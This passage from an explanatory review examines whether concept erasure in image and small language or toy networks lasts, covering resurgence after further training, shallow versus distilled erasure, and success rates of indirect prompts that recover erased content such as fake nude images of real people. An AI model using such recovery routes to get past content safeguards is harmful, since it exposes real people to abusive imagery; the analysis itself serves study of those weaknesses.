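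UCE's results hardly changed. This means little for unsafe content, because UCE had erased so little of it to begin with, but it is an advantage for celebrities and objects. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE's erasure lasts because it maps the target directly to a more general concept, such as a celebrity to "a person". If so, using the base as the anchor may make erasure more durable, even though Bui and colleagues found that it protects the target's siblings less well than other anchors. Another possible explanation is that UCE changes only the cross-attention layers.

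To explain resurgence, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a simplified diffusion model with a single matrix. They conclude that some of the erased concept must return whenever the new training uses directions that overlap with it, however slightly. But their formula guarantees this only if every training direction overlaps with the erased concept, because it uses the smallest overlap among them. The analysis still suggests why training on other celebrities might restore an erased one, since both depend on facial features.

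Language models can recover in a similar way, though not always fully. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), relearning restored much of the lost accuracy, but the model stayed further below its original accuracy when more knowledge had been removed.

### A compound in a network small enough to read

Image models are too complicated to show directly why a concept returns after unlearning. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies the question in two-layer networks. In a typical task, the network has 16 on-off inputs in four groups of four, and it must answer "yes" if every input in at least one group is on. Each group, called a clause, serves as a concept. It resembles a compound because it is present only when all its parts are.

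Researchers can read the clauses directly from the weights of such a network. Kodama and colleagues erased one clause in three ways and then trained the network only on the other clauses. They counted a clause as recovered if the network detected it at least 80% of the time within 60 passes through the data:

| Erasure method | How it works | Runs in which the clause returned |
|---|---|---|
| Task vector | Train a copy to strengthen the clause, then subtract the change | 83% |
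| Gradient ascent | Train the network to get the clause wrong | 46% |
| Distillation | Train a new network to copy the old one on everything else | 0% |

The first two methods had hardly changed the pattern of weights that represented the clause. During the later training, the weights moved almost entirely along the line between the erased network and the original. Random drift would not produce this, so Kodama and colleagues conclude that the training tends to restore the original weights.

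The clauses in this comparison shared no inputs, so the network did not rebuild the erased clause from parts it had been trained on in other clauses. The erasure was probably shallow and left the clause in place. The same two explanations are possible for resurgence in image models, where an erased celebrity may return because the model recombines facial features or because the edit only suppressed the memory.

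Distillation produced a network with quite different weights, and the clause came back only when the researchers trained the network on that clause alone. This suggests that shallow erasure is avoidable, at least in a tiny network. For a large image model, though, training a new network to copy the old one would lose much of the saving in computation that makes erasure attractive. It also wouldn't prevent recombination, because the new network would still learn the parts.

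### When making an output rarer is enough

Defenders of erasure can accept most of this evidence and reply that they never aimed to make harmful pictures impossible. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* accepts that suppressing an output may be enough for some purposes, even without a guarantee that it never appears. Suppression might satisfy a rule against showing users certain content, especially if the content appears only when someone uses the model in an unusual, adversarial way, but a law that requires a company to delete particular data would probably demand more. The paper recommends that judges and policymakers treat unlearning as a best effort with imperfect results.

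This reply is reasonable for accidental exposure. Someone who asks for a person on a beach and does not want a nude picture benefits from any drop in how often the model produces one. The reply is also partly right about deliberate misuse, because several ways of recovering a concept take skill or access that most users lack. Rusanovsky and colleagues, for example, needed the model's weights, which a company can keep private. Suriyakumar and colleagues call concept unlearning a valuable tool for developers despite its instability.

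A low success rate protects less well against someone who keeps trying. STEREO produced the target from about 3.5% of indirect prompts. If each attempt had that chance independently, someone who tried 20 times would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. At Safe Latent Diffusion's rate of 0.5%, the chance would be about 10%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm one picture can do. An unwanted picture of a cartoon character does little damage, but a fake nude picture of a real person can hurt them.

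The benefit also has to last through later training, so developers who rely on suppression would need to repeat their tests after every round, including rounds unrelated to the erased concept. If they release the weights, other people will do some of that training and may not know there is anything to test for.
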